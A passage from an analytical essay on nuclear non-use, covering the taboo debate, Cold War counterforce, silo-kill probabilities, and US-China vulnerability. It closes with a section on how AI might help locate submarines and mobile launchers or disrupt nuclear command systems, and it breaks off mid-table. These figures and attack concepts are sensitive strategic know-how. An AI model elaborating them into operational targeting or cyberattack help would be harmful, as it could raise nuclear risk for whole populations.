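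The 1991 Gulf War is harder to explain by deterrence. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally willing to fight for it, while American and allied ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Tannenwald asks why the United States did not use a small one on Iraqi troops in the desert, where it would have killed few civilians. When Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, President Bush's chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, although his officials deliberately kept Iraq uncertain about this.

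The obvious reply is that the coalition did not need nuclear weapons, since it won easily after dropping about 250,000 tons of conventional bombs in 43 days. Tannenwald answers that leaders regard nuclear weapons as a last resort only because they already carry a stigma, and that this stigma is partly why the United States built such good alternatives. But she accepts that the Soviet ability to retaliate would have pushed American planners towards conventional weapons anyway. The Gulf War therefore shows restraint without fear of retaliation, but it is much weaker evidence that this restraint required a moral norm.

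### Four explanations from self-interest

A skeptic of the nuclear taboo can try to explain non-use in each war by self-interest, but this leaves much more unexplained in some wars than in others.

| War | Were there suitable targets? | Were there enough weapons? | Could another nuclear state have retaliated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–51 | Officers disagreed | Not in the Joint Chiefs' view | The Soviet Union, mainly against American allies |
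| Korea, 1953 | Yes in China; disputed in Korea | Yes | The Soviet Union, with a growing force |
| Vietnam | Yes, according to Bundy | Yes | The Soviet Union and, from 1964, China |
| Afghanistan | Few | Yes | The United States, which armed the rebels |
| Falklands | Some, including air bases | Yes | None with a reason to do so |
| Gulf War | Some | Yes | None with a reason to do so |

**Few suitable targets.** In March 1951 a research group told the American command in the Far East that Korea offered many large targets, but that hardly any troops had trained for nuclear warfare. A trial operation that autumn confirmed that it was hard to find massed enemy troops in time to bomb them. Tannenwald notes that only the officers who wanted to use the bomb saw targets for it, and she suspects that the opponents' reluctance coloured their judgement. They could equally have opposed the bomb because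 they saw no use for it.

A government that holds back because a bomb would hit nothing worthwhile has not been deterred by the threat of retaliation. It may change its mind if it finds a better target or builds a more precise weapon.

The scarcity of nuclear weapons was a good reason not to use them in 1950, but no longer by 1953, when the American stockpile had grown to 1,187 bombs from 250 in 1949. The shortage mattered because the Joint Chiefs wanted to save their bombs for a possible war with the Soviet Union, so this reason did involve a nuclear rival. But they were worried about running out of bombs, and would have been even if the Soviets had been unable to retaliate.

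**Retaliation by a nuclear patron.** This explanation extends the retaliation argument from the target to its patron, and Bundy's remark about Vietnam is not enough to dismiss it. In the earlier example of limited nuclear use, a chance of general war above about 1 per cent made the attack a mistake. A president could therefore think Soviet retaliation very unlikely and still have good reason to fear it.

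A target's nuclear patron may also have influenced the United States through American allies. Tannenwald notes that Europeans opposed atomic weapons more than Americans did because they expected an atomic war to be fought in Europe. Some of the allied opinion that she counts as pressure from a norm may therefore have been fear of Soviet retaliation that London conveyed to Washington. Patrons do not explain non-use in the Falklands or the Gulf War, because no nuclear state was likely to start a nuclear war on behalf of Argentina or Iraq.

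A government might hold back because using the bomb once would set a precedent, making other states readier to use it later, perhaps against that government's own cities. This differs from fear of retaliation, even though the feared harm is also nuclear, because the attack would come from a country other than the original target, in a different war, possibly decades later. The fear would apply whether or not the original target had weapons that could survive a first strike. It is a self-interested reason for restraint, but it belongs to the tradition of non-use rather than to mutual vulnerability.

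The documentary evidence for concern about precedent is uneven. Tannenwald found little of it during the Korean War, more during Vietnam, and a great deal in 1991, when officials often mentioned precedent together with the taboo. This concern might also explain why Cohen's audience rejected a nuclear weapon with only conventional effects, since any nuclear explosion would have made the widely recognisable distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons less clear.

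Rationalists say that governments settled on the line between nuclear and other weapons because it was the clearest one available. Tannenwald replies that somebody first had to draw it. In 1945 people could have classed the bomb with ordinary explosives or with poison gas, and in 1948 a United Nations commission formally grouped it with chemical and biological weapons as "weapons of mass destruction". Self-interest explains fairly well why governments keep to an existing line, but it explains less well why so many people came to draw the line around every nuclear weapon, however small.

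### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine is a mixed case because it has no nuclear weapons but has received arms from three countries that do: the United States, Britain and France. President Putin has repeatedly made nuclear threats since Russia invaded in February 2022. That autumn Ukraine drove Russian forces out of most of the Kharkiv region, and they later abandoned the city of Kherson, which Russia had just declared part of its territory. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon on either occasion.

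Fear of retaliation by Ukraine's patron, the United States, is a plausible reason Russia has not used nuclear weapons there. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, warned publicly of "catastrophic consequences" for Russia if it did. The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, and President Biden had refused to send troops, so Putin might have doubted that the response would be nuclear. But even a conventional American attack on Russian forces would have hurt him badly and could have led to a general war.

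Putin also had other reasons not to use nuclear weapons. Ukrainian troops were spread along a very long front, which made them poor targets, and fallout could have drifted over land that Russia claimed. In November 2022 President Xi Jinping of China publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons, and Russia badly needed trade with China. Putin did not have to share any moral objection for Xi's opposition to matter to him, just as Eisenhower did not have to share the moral objection he complained about in 1953 for it to matter. It is unclear how much of Xi's own opposition was moral.

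No one can rank these reasons without Kremlin records, and none are available. The losses at Kherson and Kursk were humiliating, but Russia could absorb them, so the war in Ukraine has not shown what Putin would do if he faced collapse. The case fits the deterrence explanation better than the Gulf War does, but we cannot know from it whether Russia would have shown the same restraint if Ukraine had had no outside support.

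### What survey experiments found

Because leaders' motives are hard to separate, some researchers have studied the public instead, testing people's reasons by changing one detail of a story at a time. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear weapon. When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to work, fewer than one in five people preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Press and colleagues found that people who opposed nuclear use seemed to be motivated mainly by fear of setting a precedent.

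Sagan and Valentino followed this in 2017 with *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, which recreated Truman's 1945 choice in the Iran scenario described earlier. In their version, America would eventually win the ground war but lose another 20,000 soldiers. Nearly 60 per cent of respondents approved of the nuclear strike, and approval was about the same whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or two million.

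*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reused the scenario and varied the number of American soldiers at risk from 100 to 40,000. Even when the ground war would kill only 100 Americans, a significant number of people supported the nuclear strike.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery re-ran the Iran experiment for a 2020 article on saturation bombing and the laws of war. They wanted to test whether the original questions had left people enough room to consider ethics. Schwartz lists their work among studies finding that support falls when researchers first remind people of ethical norms. Public aversion may be stronger than it appears in surveys that focus mostly on military advantages, but these studies find nothing close to an absolute prohibition.

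Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, tested how people judge nuclear use by other countries. He ran three experiments in the United States and one in India, using similar stories but randomly changing which country launched the strike. Between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country. Contrary to Schwartz's prediction, they were no more likely to disapprove when an ally or partner launched the strike than when their own government did.

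Respondents were harsher on nuclear attacks by countries that were neither allies nor partners. They were also harsher on those countries' conventional attacks, so the difference is not evidence of a nuclear norm.

None of the targets in Schwartz's experiments had nuclear weapons, and he accepts that support might have been lower if they had. He also cites work by Lauren Sukin in which majorities of Americans and South Koreans opposed being the first to use nuclear weapons against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had made nuclear threats. The scenarios differ too much to compare directly, but we would expect this contrast if ordinary people also worry about retaliation.

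A target that cannot retaliate is still the right one for testing a moral norm, because any remaining reluctance must come from something other than fear of retaliation. Some reluctance remained in these experiments, as between 46 and 63 per cent of Schwartz's respondents did not support foreign nuclear use even though the scenarios stressed its benefits. He calls the taboo a myth on the grounds that a true taboo would be absolute and unthinking. Tannenwald had already written that the early norm was not a taboo in this sense and that even the later one was "not (yet)" fully robust, so they disagree partly about what "taboo" means.

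The larger difficulty is that survey respondents do not have to give the order or face an angry ally afterward. A leader might be more cautious than the public for those reasons, or less cautious if their army were about to collapse. The surveys are more informative about whether voters would restrain a leader who wanted to use the bomb, and it seems that many would not.

### Whether restraint needs a norm

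Self-preservation may well be enough to restrain two states that can destroy each other, but it cannot be the general reason for non-use, because nobody was going to destroy the United States over Iraq or Britain over the Falklands. Someone who explains non-use by self-interest can point out that both countries were winning without the bomb, and that the Joint Chiefs were short of bombs in 1950. These are good explanations, but they don't depend on mutual vulnerability, and they would no longer apply if the war went badly or the stockpile grew.

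Korea in 1953 is the hardest case to explain without a norm. The shortage of bombs had ended, and Eisenhower wanted to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon, but his secretary of state told him that other people's opinions were the obstacle. Eisenhower took those opinions into account out of self-interest. But some of the consequences he feared would have followed only because other people thought using the bomb was wrong, so his restraint depended on a norm he rejected.

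Restraint of this kind lasts only as long as leaders expect others to object. Schwartz argues that the public in allied countries would be much more forgiving of nuclear use than policymakers assume. A president who believed him would have one less reason not to use the bomb against an enemy that could not retaliate.

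## Whether mutual vulnerability lasts

A country that can retaliate now may not be able to in twenty years if a rival learns to find its submarines or builds missiles accurate enough to destroy its silos. The deterrence explanation therefore applies to two rivals only while their retaliatory forces are secure and their leaders believe they are. Jervis and Glaser expected both conditions to last. As Long (2025) explains in *Variable MADness*, they thought a superpower could cancel out its rival's expensive offensive weapons with a modest investment in its own retaliatory force, so neither would gain much by trying to escape mutual vulnerability. Yet both superpowers, especially the United States, kept buying weapons to destroy the other's nuclear forces throughout the last twenty years of the Cold War.

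### An arms race that should have stopped

Brendan Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), a history of American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979, calls the nuclear competition of those years a "massive anomaly" for nuclear revolution theory. The United States bought warheads accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos and sometimes tried to build defences for its population. It also planned for a long nuclear war, with command networks and sensors that would keep working through repeated strikes. Arms control should have been easy if extra weapons were useless, but a decade of talks achieved little more than ceilings at very high numbers.

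Lieber and Press extend the complaint to the whole nuclear age. They find it hard to believe that leaders could have misread their situation for seventy-five years, according to *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (Craig and Amadae, 2021), a critical review of Lieber and Press's book of the same name. The review adds the example of President Carter, who had once supported MAD but in 1980 signed Presidential Directive 59, which committed the United States to a strategy of fighting a nuclear war and not just threatening one.

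Some of the spending fits the theory. A state that builds quieter submarines is protecting its ability to retaliate, and it has to keep doing so as its rival's technology improves. Spending on missile accuracy does not fit the theory as easily. A city is so large that an inaccurate missile can destroy it, so a government has little reason to pay for much greater accuracy unless it wants to hit something like a silo.

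### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

Accurate warheads are useless against forces that nobody can find, and in the 1950s many strategists thought this ruled out counterforce. Brodie and Wohlstetter believed that Soviet secrecy left the United States badly informed about Soviet bases. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) shows that American intelligence was already much better than they supposed. A project called Wringer had debriefed more than 300,000 people who came back from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and had turned their accounts into maps of military sites. Spy planes and then satellites supplied the rest. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who knew about this work, complained in 1960 that his colleagues had looked like "babes in the woods" to air force audiences. He noted that Soviet bombers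 were not on alert and that their crews needed six to eight hours just to load them.

Long and Green argue that later scholars repeated the mistake with submarines. Sound can travel hundreds of miles through one layer of the deep ocean. The US Navy exploited this with SOSUS, a network of seabed hydrophones that gave American submarines and aircraft a rough area to search. Early Soviet missile submarines also had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States, so American submarines could wait for them there and follow them, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the ones they were following at least three times.

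The job became harder later in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed Delta-class submarines with much longer-range missiles. These could stay close to home, under the protection of the Soviet navy and in water too shallow for SOSUS to work well. The Americans responded with ships that towed long sonar arrays and, reportedly, by tapping Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said he had felt able to "do something quite serious to the Soviet SSBN force on very short notice". (SSBNs are nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines.)

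This is good evidence that Soviet submarines were much less safe than scholars assumed, but weaker evidence that the United States could have disarmed the Soviets. American captains would have had to sink every missile submarine at sea before any fired, and in a crisis the Soviets would probably have sent out more than usual. The finding also applies only to Soviet submarines, since nothing suggests that the Soviets could follow American ones in the same way.

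Mobile missiles were a newer problem. The Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 in 1985, and that July President Reagan issued a directive ordering an urgent programme for attacking such targets. A satellite that intercepted a launcher's radio signal could place the transmitter only within an area several kilometres across. Reading the message might locate the launcher quite precisely, if the crew reported reaching a code-named site and analysts had learned over months or years which forest clearing that name meant. American missiles would then have to hit the area before the convoy drove away. A 1988 analysis found that new procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under twelve minutes.

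Most of the evidence on how well any of this worked is secret. An official history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, spends two pages on the hunt for mobile missiles, and censors have blacked out both. Long and Green rely partly on the agency's successes against other Soviet codes and on a Russian officer who was citing Western press reports. A stealth drone designed to follow the launchers never entered service.

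Sceptics usually point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green think the comparison is misleading. The Americans had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, the Iraqi crews used landlines and couriers instead of radios, and a pilot with conventional bombs has to know exactly where a launcher is. These are real differences, though a nuclear state could also keep its launchers off the radio if it accepted that orders would take longer to arrive.

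Although the programme's results are uncertain, the National Security Agency's history gives its target as destroying at least 50 to 75 per cent of the mobile force. Just meeting that target would have left 25 to 50 of every hundred launchers, each with a warhead that could destroy much of a city. American planners were trying to reduce the damage from a Soviet attack and did not expect to prevent it. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any date.

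### Accurate warheads against silos

A missile silo can withstand a nearby nuclear explosion but not one very close to it, so its safety depends on the attacker's aim. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better accuracy and better sensors have made arsenals steadily harder to protect. Press (2023) gives the main figures from their model in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. In the model, two 335-kiloton warheads attack a silo built to withstand a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch.

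| | Minuteman III in 1985 | Minuteman III with later guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Median miss distance | 183 metres | About 120 metres |
| Chance that two warheads destroy the silo | 79 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Average number of survivors out of 200 silos | 42 | 8 |

The last row applies the percentages to 200 silos, the number that Lieber and Press use as an example of a large arsenal. Eight survivors are far fewer than 42, but they may still be enough. If each surviving missile carried ten warheads, as the largest Soviet missiles did, the victim could hit 80 targets. If each silo's survival were independent of the others', the chance of destroying all 200 would be about 1 in 3,500.

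An attacker can improve these odds by firing a third warhead at each silo, which used to be impractical. As Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*, a warhead that misses still explodes, and the explosion can destroy or deflect the next one. Once warheads are accurate enough not to miss, most failures are warheads that never arrive, and these don't interfere with the next one. If warheads succeed or fail independently, Press's 96 per cent implies that each has about an 80 per cent chance of success. With three per silo, fewer than two silos in 200 would survive on average, and the attacker would have about a one in five chance of destroying them all. With four per silo, or 800 warheads in total, that chance would be nearly three in four.

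Submarine-launched warheads have improved even more. In 1985 a single warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), which summarises Lieber and Press's article. By 2017 the chance was about 90 per cent. American submarines, which previously could destroy cities but not silos, could now destroy silos too.

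All these calculations assume that the missile is still in its silo when the warhead lands. Long and Green note that during the 1960s the Soviet Union went from needing hours to launch its missiles to being able to launch them within minutes in a crisis. Against an enemy prepared to fire on warning, the 96 per cent might apply mostly to silos whose missiles had already been launched.

Silos are also only part of most large arsenals. Lieber and Press argue that drones, radar satellites, ground sensors and much faster data processing make submarines and mobile launchers easier to find. Ludvik accepts the trend but finds the evidence thinner than for silos. Because of secrecy, Lieber and Press had to use Cold War data for submarines, which shows only how vulnerable submarines were then. Their detailed study of mobile launchers covers North Korea's road network, and they admit in a footnote that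 the results do not carry over directly to countries as big as Russia or China.

Ludvik also notes that leaders who considered disarming strikes in past crises strongly preferred conventional weapons, so the accuracy of those weapons may matter more in the long run. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* argues that conventional counterforce and missile defence together reduce the victim's margin of safety more than either would alone. A conventional attack on nuclear forces could still end the record of non-use if the victim retaliated with its surviving nuclear weapons.

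Lieber and Press still expect the most powerful countries to keep survivable forces, but they expect weaker ones to struggle. Ludvik agrees that great powers can keep such forces if they are willing to pay. The disagreement with Jervis and Glaser is therefore narrower than the word "myth" suggests, at least for the largest arsenals. Keeping retaliatory forces secure takes continual work and money, much as Wohlstetter said in 1958.

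### Mistake, self-interest or strategy

Defenders of nuclear revolution theory have usually attributed the arms race to causes other than strategy. In the version Green describes, presidents understood MAD, but the armed services, which wanted money and independence, and hawkish politicians, who had their own ideological aims, together took control of nuclear policy.

Officials could also have been wrong. In the late 1970s, advocates of new American missiles warned of a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles would be able to hit American silos and the new weapons would not yet be ready. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that this window never existed, but notes that the fear significantly influenced the American decision to seek a survivable force able to hit Soviet silos. Castillo (2021), in *The Cold Comfort of Mutually Assured Destruction*,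 describes similar shifts in confidence. Nixon's officials signed the first arms control agreement of the 1970s confident in their lead in missiles with multiple warheads. A few years later, the Soviets had put multiple warheads on their own, heavier missiles, and American officials worried that the agreement had favored the Soviets.

Green thinks the competition made strategic sense. If mutual vulnerability is delicate, a lead in counterforce might strengthen a government's hand in a crisis, reassure its allies and make its rival spend money it can't afford. He also explains that the United States was good at technology but bad at getting money from taxpayers and Congress, so it used arms control to limit numbers while it competed on quality. James Schlesinger, secretary of defense from 1973 to 1975, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made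 an agreement harder to verify.

The documents support Green's finding that civilian leaders repeatedly drove the decisions. *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) reports that he went through some 20,000 pages from three administrations and found relatively little sign of the military forcing them. Glaser, reviewing the book, still thought Green underestimated military influence on arms control, but he conceded that civilians' steady support for counterforce "remains a puzzle". Castillo adds that when the Carter administration pushed a more ambitious nuclear strategy in the late 1970s, the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that they still lacked the forces to carry it out. They may have been trying to get more weapons, but the complaint does not suggest that the generals had imposed the strategy.

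Even if civilians chose a policy, they may have chosen badly. Craig and Amadae point out that the United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and fought a ground war in Vietnam for a decade, then abandoned both policies, though officials had given strategic reasons for them throughout. Most historians now regard the refusal to recognise China as a mistake driven mainly by domestic politics. A policy can last for decades because it gives people jobs and influence that they would lose if it ended.

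There is better evidence that the competition hurt the Soviet Union. Long cites a CIA estimate from the mid-1980s that the country was spending 16 to 18 per cent of its national income on defence, probably at least double the American share. He argues that by the early 1980s its leaders were acutely afraid of losing their ability to retaliate. A reader commenting under his essay objected that Soviet leaders could easily have kept MAD and overspent because they wanted parity with the United States, a far more demanding goal. The objection has some force, since the defence budget also paid for an enormous army and is a poor guide to what the ability to retaliate cost. But if Soviet leaders did fear losing that ability, MAD was less obvious to them than Jervis supposed.

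Draining a rival's budget can also be worthwhile when nobody expects to win a nuclear war. A government might build silo-killing missiles to force its rival to replace silos with expensive mobile launchers, even if its leaders privately think a first strike would be madness. We therefore cannot tell from the purchases alone whether the leaders believed they could win a nuclear war.

### Would less damage change the decision?

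Even if the counterforce programmes had halved the number of Americans killed in a war, some scholars think this kind of damage limitation is not worth pursuing. The best-known defenders of this view are Glaser and Steve Fetter, whose 2016 article *Should the United States Reject MAD?* was about China. The argument is that a president would make the same choice either way, because a war that kills forty million people instead of eighty million is still far worse than anything he could lose by backing down.

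The earlier example of limited nuclear use gives a rough idea of how far the damage would have to fall. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000 from general war, an attacker could accept about a 1 per cent chance of general war. Halving the loss raises that to about 2 per cent, and cutting it by nine-tenths, to 100, raises it to about 9 per cent. The loss would have to fall to 10, equal to the gain, before the attacker would accept an even chance. Counterforce would therefore have to be close to perfect, or the stakes enormous, to give a leader much more freedom to attack.

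Castillo accepts Green's evidence that the United States might have escaped assured destruction by the end of the Cold War, but he doubts that this would have gained it much. The country would still have faced what he calls "mutually assured retaliation". Cold War studies estimated that even limited attacks would cause tens of millions of casualties. The bargaining advantage would have been small, and crises could have become more dangerous because striking first would again have saved some lives, as in McNamara's estimates for 1970.

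Paul Nitze, who advised or served American administrations over four decades, took the opposite view. He thought the threat to attack cities was not credible, because carrying it out after deterrence had failed would be suicidal, and that only a strong counterforce capability would persuade Moscow that it could not win. Craig and Amadae reply that the United States had massive nuclear superiority during the Berlin and Cuban crises and made major concessions anyway. "Major" overstates the removal of some obsolete missiles from Turkey, but this superiority plainly did not make Kennedy feel safe.

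Experts still disagree about where the technology is heading. Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, introduces a set of articles on small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technologies, and concludes that American prospects for damage limitation "are poor and declining". Press is struck by the improvements. For instance, a new material in the US Navy's radars has made them about 35 times as sensitive, so a few ships could help defend an area the size of the United States against missiles that survived a first strike. Both could be right, because finding and intercepting missiles can become easier than it was in 1985 while a large, well-funded opponent adds launchers and decoys faster than the attacker can deal with them. For a leader deciding whether to strike, the number of warheads that would still get through matters more than how much the technology has improved.

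### What competition means for non-use

The critics reviewed in *Just Like Yesterday?* still accept that major war between nuclear powers is unlikely. Lieber and Press give nuclear weapons the most credit, saying they have helped prevent great-power war. Green points out that the peace also fits other explanations, such as the division of power between two superpowers or growing economic ties, so it cannot prove much by itself.

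Decades of arms racing refute the no-competition claim, but they don't by themselves show that non-use between rivals is fragile. Before striking, someone with the authority to launch would have to expect a tolerable outcome, or at least one clearly better than waiting to be struck. Most of the advantages Green lists, such as reassured allies and an exhausted opponent, come in peacetime.

Lieber and Press place the missing step in a conventional war, where it is easiest to imagine. Once fighting has begun and the weaker side might use its nuclear weapons at any moment, a president could decide that losing two cities now is better than losing ten next week. His staff could convince him of this even if their estimate of two cities was wrong, perhaps by showing him a model like the one for silos and a map of where most of the mobile launchers were that morning.

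The weaker side might also fire early for fear of losing its weapons, or let junior officers fire them. An arms race can therefore make nuclear use more likely without giving anyone a usable first strike.

The historical record is a partial check, because the security of Soviet forces varied widely. The bombers that Marshall described in 1960 were hours from readiness. In 1970, American submarines were following Soviet ones closely enough to hit them, and according to Long, Soviet leaders doubted their own deterrent in the early 1980s. The United States did not attack in any of those periods. Ludvik adds that stronger powers have considered disarming strikes on small nuclear arsenals in several crises but have never carried one out. He attributes this mostly to the fear of conventional retaliation, but also to alliances, norms and geography.

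Non-use therefore seems to last even when there is considerable doubt that retaliation would work. Waltz would say a slim chance of losing a city is enough to deter leaders, while Ludvik's list suggests they had other reasons to hold back. But the United States was not fighting the Soviet Union in any of those years, so no president had to decide what to do about the unloaded bombers while his own army was losing.

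## The United States and China, and what AI does to nuclear vulnerability

For most of the nuclear age, China was the major rival that the United States had the best chance of disarming. As recently as 2020, it had only about 200 operational warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that it now has about 600, with more in production. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gave a similar figure in 2025, but Kristensen and Korda also prepare that estimate, so it isn't independent. The American government expects China to have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030 and possibly 1,500 by 2035, according to the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*. For comparison, the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

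### Could China retaliate today?

The United States could certainly destroy China after absorbing a Chinese attack, because American missile submarines at sea would survive. Mutual vulnerability therefore depends on how much damage China could do after an American first strike.

China has been building hundreds of new silos for intercontinental missiles. At the accuracy Press gives for modern Minuteman warheads, a US attack on 300 silos with two warheads each would leave about 12 intact. It would use 600 warheads, more than a third of what New START allowed, and the United States would still have to deter Russia with the rest. Some of the silos may be empty, but an attacker who didn't know which ones would have to hit them all.

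The other Chinese missiles are harder to target. Some travel on trucks, and others are on submarines that mostly stay near the Chinese coast. China also has nuclear-capable bombers, so it now has a triad of land, sea and air forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. In July 2026 China fired a missile into the Pacific in only its third such test, after one in the 1980s and another in 2024.

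Not all 600 warheads could reach the American mainland, since some are for shorter-range missiles. If 300 could reach it and a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, 30 would be left. That is within the range Glaser gives for destroying a society, tens to a few hundred targets, and far more than Waltz thought necessary to deter. Nobody outside the two governments knows how many would survive, and the governments may not know either. But an American president could not count on escaping retaliation, so the two countries are very probably mutually vulnerable now.

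### Why Washington rarely says so

American officials have come close to admitting this. Kadlec (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence, told a House subcommittee in April that the United States faced two nuclear peers for the first time in its history. Colby's speech to the War College in May took mutual vulnerability as its starting point. But calling China a peer does not commit the United States to remaining vulnerable to its weapons, and Washington has made no such promise to Beijing.

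One reason is that allies might react badly to the promise. Japan relies on an American threat to use nuclear weapons on its behalf, and if a president announced that Chinese missiles could hit Los Angeles, the Japanese might wonder whether he would risk that city to defend Tokyo. Members of Congress who want a larger arsenal would also call the promise a surrender.

Military policy is another reason. According to the Atlantic Council, longstanding American strategy includes counterforce weapons to limit damage as far as practicable if deterrence fails. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists this among the main differences between American strategy and that of the other two nuclear powers (2026). Its workshop summary also includes the complaint that Washington has not yet changed its forces in response to China's build-up. The United States has therefore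 neither explicitly accepted its vulnerability to China nor made much progress in escaping it.

The most visible US attempt to escape nuclear vulnerability is Golden Dome, a plan for much larger air and missile defences that President Trump announced in January 2025. The existing system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and was meant to stop a small attack, such as one from North Korea. Golden Dome would add interceptors in space.

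A Chinese planner could see Golden Dome as preparation for an American first strike, because the defence might stop the few Chinese missiles that survived the strike, even though it could never stop a full Chinese attack. An American planner could see China's new silos as preparation for coercion, when they may be a precaution against such a strike. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) argues that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the US-China nuclear relationship, more than deliberate design does.

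### Finding every submarine and launcher

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote an article for *Foreign Affairs* and gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about how AI might end this vulnerability. AI could help a state destroy its rival's whole arsenal, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fires. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI probably won't make any of these reliable enough to attempt.

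Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly have to listen for them. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean bends it while background noise, which increases every year as shipping grows, masks it. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, though it is considerably smaller for China's submarines, which usually stay near home.

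AI might help find submarines by combining weak clues that a human analyst would miss. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and its movement can leave a faint wake that satellite radar may pick up. Software could compare these signs with sonar recordings and intercepted messages, then send underwater drones to look. Pimpale (2026) says in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that satellites sending pulses of light into the sea could detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather.

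Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only occasional positions and drones would have to follow each submarine between sightings. Tracking by drone is probably the least feasible step. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that small underwater drones have little power and cannot easily communicate. Even for submarines that must pass through known chokepoints, as China's do, monitoring would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as software.

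China would also resist efforts to track its submarines. Winter-Levy suggests that a navy could jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. It could also sabotage sensors near its coast and lay its own sensors to protect its submarines. He cites Tom Stefanick, who has studied these moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

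The attacker would need to find all the submarines at once. If there were six, and it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, at least one would escape about a quarter of the time. Winter-Levy says a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, which is true of the largest American boats. Chinese submarines carry only twelve missiles each, but a president would still have reason to fear a strike of that size.

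Mobile launchers are easier to see but move quickly. They hide under bridges and netting or in tunnels, and Horowitz stresses that knowing where one is isn't enough, because the attacker still has to pass the position to a missile crew and the missile has to fly there. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach China from the United States, long enough for a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour to cover 20 kilometres. Pimpale expects a large network of radar satellites to find the launchers. He also suggests shortening the victim's warning by firing missiles from submarines on low trajectories, so that they cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. A truck would move less than 7 kilometres in that time, but the attacker would first have to bring its submarines close to China without alarming anyone.

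AI could make an attacker's chances better than these separate figures suggest, because one program reading every sensor might find the whole fleet or miss all of it. The attacker could practise tracking in peacetime by checking the software's estimates against submarines leaving and returning to port, but it could not practise against a country that had gone on alert, sent out every launcher and switched on every decoy. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an aide who said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. A president who acted on that claim would be risking American cities on software that had never been tested against a country on alert.

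### Stopping the order to retaliate

An attacker that couldn't find every weapon might instead attack command and control. It would have to disable every part of the system at once and keep it disabled until it had destroyed the remaining weapons.

AI systems are already good at finding flaws in software, so cyberattack is the obvious way to use them against nuclear forces. The weapons themselves are hard to attack this way. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that they are not connected to a network and that both warheads and missiles can work with very old technology. The systems that carry launch orders are a more plausible target. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could hack China's warning system outright, but he thinks AI like Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, could confuse or delay the system's operators.

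A delay would help only an attacker that was ready to exploit it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, points out that nuclear command systems have backup personnel, hardened satellites and airborne command posts. It concludes that an attack on the leadership would more realistically give the attacker minutes or hours to hunt for the remaining weapons, which it would still need to be able to find.

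Some countermeasures are also simple. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The letter is kept in a safe, where hackers cannot alter it. China could give local commanders similar instructions, but this would make an unauthorised launch easier. It would also be a large change for China, which has traditionally kept tight central control and stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles.

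### Shooting down the survivors

The table shows how much missile defence could add to a first strike. It starts with 300 Chinese warheads able to reach the United States and assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

| First strike destroys | Defence stops | Warheads that arrive on average | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | None | 30 | Practically zero |
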